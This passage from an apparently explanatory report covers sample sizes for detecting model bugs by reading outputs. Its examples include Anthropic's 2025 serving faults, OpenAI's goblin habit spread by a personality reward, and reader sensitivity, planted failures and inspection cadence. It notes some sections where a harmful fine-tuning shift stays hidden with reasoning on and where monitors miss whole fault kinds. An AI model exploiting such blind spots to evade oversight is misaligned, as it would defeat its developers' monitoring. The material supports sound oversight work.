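Three readings per stratum achieve most of the gain on the concentrated bug while only slightly reducing the chance of detecting the diffuse one. The right minimum depends on how large a share of a stratum's outputs a bug must spoil before the inspector cares. Five readings give at least a 95% chance of detecting a bug that spoils half of a stratum's outputs, but a bug that spoils a tenth requires 29. With 50 strata, that is 1,450 readings.

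Chen and colleagues start with one test in each stratum, then assign each further test to the stratum with the lowest sampling rate so far. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025), a study of agents that operate mobile phones, sets a minimum sample for each stratum and divides the rest of the sample in proportion to stratum size. Both rules ensure that every stratum is read, and both approach proportional sampling as the number of readings grows.

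Strata help only if the bug is more common in some of them than in others. The error that exposed Claude's reasoning to its reward code affected only three parts of the training mix, so stratifying by task type would have worked well, while stratifying by prompt language might not have helped. If inspectors don't know which division matters, it is safer to choose most of the outputs they read at random.

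Inspectors can combine both sets of readings to detect a bug, but they need to separate or weight the sets to estimate its rate. *RealCompanion* (2026), a dataset for testing how well models understand people from long conversation records, has a proportional sample of 1,227 messages and another 373 selected because answering them requires memory. It uses only the proportional sample to estimate rates in ordinary traffic.

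### Anthropic's serving bugs of 2025

Three faults that affected Claude models in August and September 2025 were unevenly spread across servers, platforms and users. They were serving faults, or errors in the systems that run a finished model for its users, rather than objective bugs. The models' training and what they had learned stayed the same, but someone reading outputs faces a similar sampling problem with both kinds of fault.

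Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says that the first fault began on August 5. It sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could accept up to a million tokens at once. At first, it affected about 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers greatly increased the misrouting. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

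The rates were very different on the Amazon and Google cloud platforms that offer Claude. The table shows how many randomly chosen replies an inspector would have had to read for a 95% chance of including a misrouted one.

| Place and time | Share of Sonnet 4 requests misrouted | Readings for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Initial rate, from August 5 | 0.8% | 373 |
| Worst hour, August 31 | 16% | 18 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
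| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | under 0.0004% | over 748,000 |

Someone who checked only Vertex AI would almost certainly have found nothing, even while the problem was at its worst elsewhere. The numbers are minimums, because a misrouted reply can look normal. If only one in ten misrouted replies had been visibly worse, someone checking at the initial rate would have had to read about 3,700 replies instead of 373.

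The fault also hit some users repeatedly. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, later messages in the same conversation were likely to go there too. If every follow-up had stayed with the first server, an inspector who sent 100 messages in one conversation at the initial rate would have had a 0.8% chance of encountering the fault, compared with 55% for one message in each of 100 separate conversations.

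About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Other users saw normal performance, which Anthropic says led to confusing and contradictory reports. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4 and finished rolling it out on its own platform and Vertex AI by September 16, with Bedrock due by September 18.

The second fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the reply, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. It did not affect customers on other companies' platforms. A person could have recognised many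 of these failures from a single output, and Anthropic has since added an automatic test for unexpected characters.

The third fault came from new code that Anthropic deployed on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates) for choosing the next token. The code exposed an error in the compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. As a result, the system sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the error until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing it had solved the underlying problem.

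Anthropic confirmed the third fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 traffic. The fault appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and could depend on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. A prompt might fail once and work the next time. Reading many outputs from the same prompt on a test machine could have missed the fault if the machine's settings differed from those on the affected servers.

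Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and released changes to small groups of users first. It says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and that these missed the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Complaints began in early August but looked like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on August 29, it didn't immediately connect them with that day's routing change.

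The postmortem doesn't state how many outputs the spot checks covered or how engineers chose them, so outsiders can't calculate how likely the checks were to find a fault. It reports that privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, which made the failures harder to examine and reproduce. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so they looked like random decline instead of three separate problems.

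Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on its production systems. Testing in production matters for a routing fault, because an inspector who sends requests straight to a correctly configured server will never see the fault, however many outputs they read.

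## How many outputs reveal a slight shift in frequency

A reader can tell from a single Thai word in an English answer that something has gone wrong. Other bugs only make a model use a phrase more often or write longer answers, and every output may still look acceptable. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases that ChatGPT users reported, including "sensible little goblin" and a remark that ovens are "filthy little goblins", either of which a human writer might have used.

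One clear failure proves that a fault exists, but one mention of a goblin doesn't, because a sound model also mentions goblins now and then. The inspector needs baseline outputs from an earlier or known-good model to see whether the word has become more common.

Chance alone produces small differences from a baseline. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. This difference isn't reliable evidence that the second model is better, because each count has a standard deviation of about 5.

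### Comparing two proportions

Before counting, the inspector has to choose a significance level, which is the chance of reporting a change when there is none, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a change of a stated size. Common choices are 5% and 80%.

Let p₁ be the share of baseline outputs with the feature, p₂ the share for the new model, and d the difference between them. If the inspector reads n independent outputs from each model, the standard error of the observed difference is

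SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

If nothing has changed, the observed difference stays within 1.96 standard errors of zero 95% of the time, so the inspector reports a change only when it goes beyond that. If the true difference is d, the observed one is above d − 0.84 SE 80% of the time. The power is therefore 80% when d − 0.84 SE equals the threshold of 1.96 SE, or d = 2.80 SE. Solving for n gives

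n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d².

| Baseline share | New share | Outputs from each model | Expected cases, baseline | Expected cases, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 9,800 | 4,900 | 5,100 |
| 1% | 2.75% | 940 | 9 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 0.275% | 9,600 | 10 | 26 |

For a rare feature, the number of cases matters more than the number of outputs. In the last two rows, which both describe an increase of 175%, the inspector needs about 10 cases from the baseline and 26 from the new model. Smaller increases require many more cases. Detecting a doubling from 0.1% takes about 23,500 outputs from each model, while 2,995 outputs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one clear failure that occurs at a rate of 0.1%.

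Reading a hundred outputs from each model gives only about a 6% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 52%, barely above the 5% chance of a false alarm. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing evaluation results, warns that a two-point gap on a test with a few thousand items is often within the noise. With 3,000 outputs from each model, the chance of detecting this shift is still only about 34%.

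Raising the power to 95% increases the requirement from 9,800 outputs to about 16,200. An inspector with a very large archive of earlier outputs can treat the baseline share as known, and then needs only about 4,900 outputs, all from the new model.

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) asks whether a rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% would be a real change. The formula requires about 4,050 answers from each model to detect a rise that large. Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. Any difference between the samples is noise, including any caused by a judge model that scores answers inconsistently. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from the tested model rather than the judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

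### Shifts in an average

Some features, such as the length of a reply, are amounts. If d is the shift in the average, measured in standard deviations, each group has a variance of 1 and the same derivation gives n = 15.7/d². Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounds the constant up to 16 so that drug researchers can memorise the rule:

n ≈ 16/d² in each group.

Suppose that replies vary in length with a standard deviation of 150 words and a bug adds 15 words to the average. Then d, the shift divided by the standard deviation, is 0.1, and the inspector needs about 1,600 replies from each model. Detecting a shift of half a standard deviation takes 64 replies from each model, and detecting a shift of 0.02 standard deviations takes 40,000.

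*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's scores for sycophancy, or excessive praise and agreement, on a scale from 1 to 10. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, each over about 4,000 automated investigations. By Lehr's rule, samples of that size can detect a shift of 0.063 standard deviations.

Wu and colleagues had no figures for the uncertainty, so they don't claim that the difference is significant. But scores between 1 and 10 that average 1.77 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2.5, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.053. The observed difference is at least three times that. Chance is an unlikely explanation if the investigations were independent, but a more plausible one if many of them shared a scenario.

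### Reading both models' answers to the same prompts

An inspector can reduce the noise by giving both models the same prompts. For a yes-or-no feature, only the prompts where one answer has the feature and the other doesn't contribute to the difference. If D is the share of such prompts, then

n = 7.85 × (D − d²)/d².

For the shift from 50% to 52%, the required number of prompts falls as the models agree more often.

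| Prompts where the two answers differ (D) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 |

The first row covers the case where the two models' answers to the same prompt are unrelated, so sharing prompts doesn't reduce the number of outputs that must be read. This can happen even when the two models are copies of each other. If the model uses a phrase half the time on every prompt, the copies will differ on about half the prompts by chance.

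Miller gives an example in which the saving is larger. Each model's average score on a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, and the aim is to detect a three-point difference. Asking both models the same questions halves the variance, from 1/6 to 1/12, so the number of questions needed falls from about 1,450 to about 730. (Miller gives a variance of 1/9 and 969 questions, which appears to be a slip.) This assumes the inspector knows each model's average score on every question. With a single right-or-wrong answer per question, the randomness of the answers remains, and the number of questions falls only from about 4,360 to about 3,630.

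Wang measured the effect on more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that giving both models the same questions usually produces about half the variance of giving them different ones. That would reduce the number of prompts needed from 9,800 to about 4,900, but Wang's results come from tests whose questions have correct answers and may not hold for style.

Averaging several answers to each question can help further when the number of questions is fixed. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference must be at least about 11 points to be significant with unpaired analysis. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. But if new prompts are easy to obtain, reading answers to them is still a better use of time than reading more answers to the same prompts. In another of Wang's examples, averaging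 36 answers per task would make the standard error about four times smaller, while using 36 times as many tasks would make it six times smaller.

Shared prompts also remove a bias that a larger sample cannot fix. If more users ask about fantasy games this month, goblins will appear in more outputs even if the model hasn't changed. Wu and colleagues therefore call for a baseline with a similar purpose and audience. They also point out that longer responses give any pattern more chances to appear, so a model may seem to have developed a new tendency when it is only writing more.

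It is prudent to save baseline outputs while the old model still exists. Wu and colleagues report that the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model on September 25, 2026, without changing the name developers use to request it.

### The limit for any method

A cleverer analysis can reduce these sample sizes only so far. The limit depends on how much the two models' outputs overlap, which statisticians can measure with the Hellinger divergence. If outcome i has probability pᵢ under one model and qᵢ under the other, the divergence is

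h² = 1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ).

The Hellinger distance h is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. For n independent outputs the overlap is (1 − h²)^n, which shrinks as n grows in the same way as the chance that none of the n outputs is a failure.

If the two explanations are equally likely beforehand, the number of samples needed to tell them apart is, up to a constant factor, log(1/δ)/h², where δ is the tolerated chance of error (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024, *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*). For a fixed chance of error, this simplifies to 1/h², which *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits to the statistician Lucien Le Cam.

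For a feature that goes from 50% to 52% of outputs,

h² = 1 − √(0.5 × 0.52) − √(0.5 × 0.48) ≈ 0.0002,

and 1/h² is about 5,000. The same calculation gives about 450 for the shift from 1% to 2.75% and 4,600 for the shift from 0.1% to 0.275%. The sample sizes in the first table are all about twice these numbers, so the simple test already comes close to the limit.

The divergence also explains why detecting a slight shift takes many more outputs than detecting a clear failure. If the baseline never shows a fault and the new model shows it at a small rate p, h² is about p/2, so the sample grows as 1/p. If the feature already occurs at rate p and changes by a small amount d, h² is about d²/[8p(1 − p)], so the sample grows as 1/d² and halving the shift quadruples the number of outputs needed.

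These figures treat each output as a yes or a no. A bug that also changes tone and length makes whole outputs differ more, so a method that uses the full text may need fewer of them. But if the bug changes only how often one word appears, the rest of the text contains no evidence of it, and no method can do better than counting the word.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real bug of this kind. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for both words to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

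The increase was much more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality. One option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and to treat the world as strange. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 27 times as often as the average response (66.7/2.5). The other 97.5% of responses contained 33.3% of the mentions, so they mentioned goblins at about a third of the average rate (33.3/97.5). The Nerdy rate was about 78 times theirs.

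OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with either word. Comparing outputs for the same task helped, as it does in paired reading, because some tasks call for more whimsy than others.

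The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet as creature words became more common in responses with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit spread beyond those instructions, and thinks that reusing model outputs as training examples can strengthen such a habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. It also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

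OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training, and as soon as employees tested it in Codex, they noticed how often it mentioned goblins. OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Wired first reported the instruction, according to Mother Jones.

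OpenAI's account doesn't include the frequency of the word "goblin" before GPT-5.1, so any sample size for this case depends on an assumed starting frequency. In the next table, the reported increases are treated as changes in the share of outputs containing each word.

| Assumed share before GPT-5.1 | Outputs per model, "goblin" (up 175%) | Outputs per model, "gremlin" (up 52%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 940 | 7,200 |
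| 0.1% | 9,600 | 73,000 |
| 0.01% | 96,000 | 731,000 |

Users' impressions don't supply the missing rate. In the Hacker News post *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2 claimed that the word "goblin" came up in over half of conversations. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post, reports that about an hour of trying OpenAI's models produced no goblins in basic single-turn chats. Both accounts could be accurate if the two people used different settings or kinds of conversation. Another copy of the LessWrong post, *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, reports better evidence from Arena, a site where people compare models. Arena plotted successive GPT models' use of creature words in its traffic and confirmed the rise.

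An inspector who had thought to compare personalities could have found the pattern by reading far fewer responses. If 0.1% of all responses mentioned a goblin when OpenAI measured the Nerdy share, the rate would have been about 2.7% in Nerdy responses and 0.03% elsewhere. About 300 responses from each group would then have been enough to detect the difference with 80% power.

The choice of setting can also hide a shift completely. Kaplan took a small model that reasons before answering and fine-tuned it on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Reading more answers with reasoning on, the default, would have done little to reveal the shift.

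### Not knowing which feature to count

OpenAI's researcher suggested two words to check. An inspector without such a suggestion might compare the frequencies of 1,000 words. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of them would appear to have changed even if the models were identical.

The usual correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 1,000 words, each word is tested at the 0.005% level, so the threshold rises from 1.96 standard errors to 4.06. The constant in the sample-size formula rises from 7.85 to about 24, which roughly triples the required sample. The table shows the effect on the shift from 0.1% to 0.275%.

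| Words tested | Outputs from each model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,600 |
| 10 | 16,300 |
| 100 | 22,800 |
| 1,000 | 29,300 |
| 1,000,000 | 48,400 |

The required sample size grows slowly with the number of words being checked, and software can count them all in one pass. If a company already has millions of stored outputs, tripling the sample takes very little extra work. It takes much more when people have to judge each output for something like unearned praise, or when a model has to generate long transcripts for the comparison.

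Combining all the traits into one overall score avoids the correction but can dilute the shift. Suppose a test covers seven traits equally and only one of them changes, from 50% to 64%. The overall score moves from 50% to 52%, and detecting that takes about 9,800 answers from each model. Testing the traits separately, with the correction for seven comparisons, takes about 2,100 answers from each model, or 306 per trait. Similarly, in Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven traits didn't move although two of the traits shifted clearly.

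### A hunch followed by a count

A person who reads outputs for other reasons can suggest a word, and software can then count it. Correcting for multiple tests increases the required sample by about 21% when there are two words to test, as in OpenAI's first check, and by about 200% when there are a thousand words.

A hunch needs to be tested on different outputs from the ones that prompted it. A reader will notice whichever words happened to be common in one batch, so counting those words in the same batch in effect tests every word the reader might have noticed. Wu and colleagues recommend separate samples for finding patterns and testing them. Kaplan did this, writing new questions for the two traits that had shifted in the preliminary run.

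A reader's hunch that a word has become more common is weak evidence on its own. If "goblin" rises from 0.1% to 0.275% of outputs, someone who reads 1,000 outputs has a 76% chance of seeing the word in at least two of them, but the chance was already 26% at the old rate. Still, employees and users read many outputs in the course of their work, so a company can collect candidate words from their hunches with little extra work.

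People can also notice things that a word count would miss. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

Goblins were easy to notice because the word is strange and the relative increase was large. A reader is very unlikely to notice that "however" has gone from 50% of outputs to 52%. If nobody suspects the word, finding the change among 1,000 candidate words takes about 30,000 outputs from each model.

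## How often a reader recognises a failure that is on the page

A person reading for faults will miss some, but the calculations so far have mostly assumed that the reader recognises every failure. Reader sensitivity, s, is the chance that a reader recognises a failure in an output that contains one. It corresponds to a monitor's recall.

A random output contains a failure with probability p, and the reader then recognises it with probability s. Each reading therefore reveals the fault with probability sp, and

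detection probability = 1 − (1 − sp)^n.

The table applies this to a fault in 1% of outputs.

| Reader sensitivity (s) | Readings for 95% | Chance of detection after 299 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 95% |
| 90% | 332 | 93% |
| 70% | 427 | 88% |
| 50% | 598 | 78% |
| 30% | 998 | 59% |
| 10% | 2,995 | 26% |
| 0% | no number is enough | 0% |

The required sample grows roughly as 1/s, where s is the reader's sensitivity, the share of failures they recognise. A reader who misses half the failures therefore has to read about twice as many outputs. If the reader notices no failures in n outputs, the rule-of-three upper bound on the failure rate becomes 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. For 300 outputs and a sensitivity of 70%, the bound is 1.4% instead of 1%.

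The last row covers faults that leave no trace in the answers, as can happen when reasoning reaches the reward code by mistake.

An average recognition rate, like a monitor's average recall, can hide kinds of fault that the reader misses every time. If a reader always recognises seven kinds of bug out of ten and never the other three, the average is 70%, and reading more outputs can't raise the chance of finding a bug of a random kind above 70%. The figure of 427 is right only if the reader has a 70% chance of recognising each failure that the bug in question produces.

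### Rare targets in pictures

Much of the evidence on how people miss rare things comes from experiments with pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. For a fault in 1% of outputs, the same fall in sensitivity, from 93% to 70%, would raise the required sample from 321 to 427.

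Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, got similar results from ten people who had to stick with their first answers. They missed 10% of tools when half the displays had one and 31% when 2% did. Another ten people, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed 4% and 10% at those same rates. Fleck and Mitroff conclude that people had often seen the tool but had already pressed the usual key for "absent", since they spent less than three seconds on each display. However, Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite later work in which letting people correct their answers didn't help with harder searches.

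Someone reading model outputs works much more slowly, so a study of radiologists is probably a better guide. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to the regular workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, but many of the missed cancers were clearly visible. Of the 15 missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

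Not every study finds that rarity increases misses. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study from 2003 in which rarity made no significant difference to accuracy. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people more reluctant to report a target, but it didn't reliably change how well they could tell targets from other things. This may explain some of the disagreement, because a study that measures only this ability can find no effect even when people report fewer targets. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which suggests that some weaker results went unpublished and that the average effect is somewhat too high.

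Most of these experiments put targets in 2% to 5% of displays, but model faults can be far rarer. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

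If readers of model outputs behaved like these players, detecting a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs would require 325 readings, and detecting one that occurs in 0.1% would require about 11,100, or 34 times as many. These estimates are probably pessimistic, because players of a game may be less careful than paid inspectors.

### From pictures to prose

The effect may be smaller in reading, for two reasons. A short output takes minutes to read, so few misses will come from pressing a key too soon. Readers also seldom learn whether they judged an output correctly, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments that gave feedback after every display.

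Without feedback, rarity can even make people less strict about what they count as a target. Caruso and colleagues discuss work by Levari and others in which people judged one item at a time. As threatening faces or unethical experiments became rarer, people counted more doubtful cases as threatening or unethical. Inspecting a model's answer seems more like judging whether an experiment is ethical than like looking for a tool.

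On the other hand, the radiologists in the clinic also worked slowly and without immediate feedback, and they still missed 30%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes three ways to miss something in a scan. The radiologist's eyes may never land on it, they may pass over it in less than about half a second, or the radiologist may look at it carefully and decide that it is harmless. A reader can likewise skip, skim or misjudge a passage. Radiologists who scrolled through a stack of images seemed to leave more of it unsearched than they would with a single flat image, and people reading long agent transcripts probably do the same.

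*Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) describes a test in which a programmer and two clinical psychologists reviewed a software specification without knowing that it contained three planted errors. All three reviewers noticed an ethical problem, which involved surveillance with a buried opt-out. Only the programmer noticed a security hole in how the software handled database queries. The programmer also partly noticed a logical contradiction that the psychologists missed. Three people are too few to estimate a rate, but in this test, whether a reviewer noticed an error depended on the error and on what the reviewer knew.

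Machine reviewers also detect some kinds of error much more often than others. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewed scientific manuscripts with 145 known errors. The better model detected up to 71% of invalid statistical claims, but neither model detected any reversed trends. Telling the models to verify the manuscript's claims raised the overall detection rate from 12% to 22%. Specific instructions may help human readers too.

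The picture studies are good evidence that readers will miss some failures, but they don't provide a value of s for prose. A company that needs that value should measure it with its own readers.

### Long sessions

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. CREST, a British security research centre, warns in its guide *detecting rare targets* that how long someone spends on a task can affect their performance.

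Suppose that a reader's sensitivity falls steadily from 90% to 50% over 299 outputs, which take about 15 hours to read at three minutes each. The average sensitivity is 70%, so the chance of detecting a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs is 88%. If three people each read a third of the outputs, and each person's sensitivity falls only from 90% to about 77%, the chance rises to 92%. The rate of decline is invented, but sharing the work will help whenever readers tire.

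A reader who goes through the outputs one type of task at a time gives the last type the least attention, so failures in that type are harder to find. Shuffling the outputs prevents this.

### A second reader

If two readers each recognise 70% of the failures they read and their misses are independent, both miss a given failure with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so together they find 91%. For a failure that occurs in 1% of outputs, adding the second reader cuts the required sample from 427 outputs to 328.

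Having two people read the same 328 outputs takes 656 readings. If they read different outputs, they would need only 427 readings for the same 95% chance of catching a failure, and 656 would give them a 99% chance. A second reading helps only if the output is faulty and the first reader missed it, which happens 0.3% of the time here, whereas a new output is faulty 1% of the time. The second reader should therefore read new outputs when they are plentiful. Double reading is more useful when the supply is limited, as with outputs a monitor has flagged.

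Adding a second reader usually helps less than it would if the readers' misses were independent, because a failure that is hard for one person tends to be hard for another. Chen and Howe report that when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. If each reader misses 30% of failures and the correlation between their misses is ρ, both miss a failure with probability 0.09 + 0.21ρ. A correlation of 0.5 lowers the pair's sensitivity from 91% to about 80%, and at a correlation of 1 the second reader catches nothing the first missed.

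The size of the correlation seems to depend on the task. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people saw the same displays twice. In one kind of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected if misses were random. But in *Error-prone states in visual search*, Wolfe and Choi (2025) describe a simple search for a T among Ls in which missing a target once hardly changed the chance of missing it again. Failures in model outputs vary a lot in how hard they are to spot, so correlated misses seem more likely. Choosing readers with different backgrounds should reduce the correlation, as the programmer and the psychologists showed.

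### Planting known failures

An inspector can measure s by adding outputs with known failures to the ordinary pile and counting how many the readers report. The radiology study used this method, and Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could make it a routine check.

Suppose readers find 14 of 20 planted failures. The estimate of s is 70%, but with only 20 failures the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 46% to 88%. For a fault that occurs in 1% of outputs, the required sample is therefore between about 340 and 650 outputs, and a cautious inspector will read 650. If readers find 70 of 100, the interval narrows to 60% to 79%, and the required sample is between about 380 and 500 outputs.

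The planted failures should be nearly as rare as real ones. If an inspector puts 20 of them among 100 outputs, readers will come to expect failures and may catch more of them than usual. The radiologists found 88% of the cancers when half the cases had one. An inspector who relied on that figure would read 339 outputs. If the true sensitivity were 70%, the chance of detecting the fault would then be 91% instead of 95%.

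Keeping planted failures rare takes a lot of reading. At a rate of 1%, testing a reader on 20 planted failures requires 2,000 outputs, or 100 hours of reading at three minutes each. A single inspection requires 427 outputs, or 21 hours. It is more practical to plant a few failures in every inspection and add up the results over several months, as Evans and colleagues did.

Frequent planted failures can also help keep readers alert. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier set of seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Chen and Howe planted enough targets that 44% of images contained one, and told people in advance. In their more realistic experiment, people found more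 of the real targets than pairs of searchers did, but they also raised more false alarms. An inspector who can check each suspected failure may accept the extra false alarms, but the results would be weak evidence of how well people read when failures are rare.

Planted failures also have to resemble real ones. CREST notes that fake threat images in airport scanners may not look real enough to make threats seem more common. Faulty outputs saved from earlier bugs are therefore better to plant than invented ones.

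Planted failures, however realistic, can only measure sensitivity to the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. In an experiment that Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists looked for small white nodules in chest scans, and one scan contained a picture of a gorilla. Only four reported it. If a reader had the same 17% chance of noticing each instance of an unforeseen fault that appears in 1% of outputs, they would have to read about 1,800 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing it at least once, even if they had found 70% of the planted failures.

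The gorilla is an extreme example, because the radiologists were looking for a specific target and the gorilla was nothing like it. Someone who reads without a checklist may do better, but practice at finding one kind of failure may not help with others. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which looking for a water bottle that appeared in 44% of luggage images did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

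Wolfe also reports that finding one target can make people less likely to report a second in the same image. A reader who marks an obvious formatting error may therefore overlook a more serious fault later in the same output. Planting two failures in some outputs would show how often this happens.

### Suspicions that turn out to be wrong

Readers, like monitors, raise false alarms. In the clinic, the radiologists flagged 20% of the planted mammograms without cancer. A reader with the same error rates who read 1,000 outputs, ten of them faulty, would flag seven of the faulty outputs and 198 sound ones, so only 3.4% of the flagged outputs would be faulty.

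If reading an output takes three minutes and checking a suspicion takes ten, reading the 1,000 outputs takes 50 hours and checking the 205 suspicions takes another 34. A reader with a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag about 27 outputs, which would take less than five hours to check. The inspector should allow for checking time when deciding how many outputs to read.

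## How checkpoint cadence affects the time a bug goes unnoticed

Inspectors have to decide how often to read outputs as well as how many to read. A training run can last for weeks, and a bug that starts the day after one reading will affect the model at least until the next. Developers may then have to throw away all the training done since the bug began.

### The average delay and the longest waits

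Suppose someone reads a batch of n new outputs every T days, and each batch has the same probability d of revealing the bug. If each output shows the bug with probability p, then d is 1 − (1 − p)^n for a perfect reader and 1 − (1 − sp)^n for a reader with sensitivity s.

A bug that starts at a random moment waits T/2 days on average for the first reading. Finding it takes 1/d readings on average, and each reading after the first adds another T days. The mean delay is therefore

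T/2 + (1/d − 1)T = T(1/d − 1/2).

Some bugs last much longer than the mean. Take a stretch of time that covers m whole intervals and a fraction u of another. It contains m + 1 readings with probability u and m readings otherwise, so the chance that the bug is still unnoticed at the end is (1 − d)^m × (1 − ud). Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for u gives

delay exceeded 5% of the time = T × {m + [1 − 0.05/(1 − d)^m]/d},

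where m is the largest whole number for which (1 − d)^m is at least 0.05.

The table applies both formulas to readings of 100 outputs. The delays are in intervals, so "3.0" means three days with daily readings and three weeks with weekly ones.

| Failure rate p | Chance of detection per reading | Mean delay | Delay exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 3% | 95% | 0.55 | 1.0 |
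| 1% | 63% | 1.08 | 3.0 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 10.0 | 29.9 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 100 | 300 |

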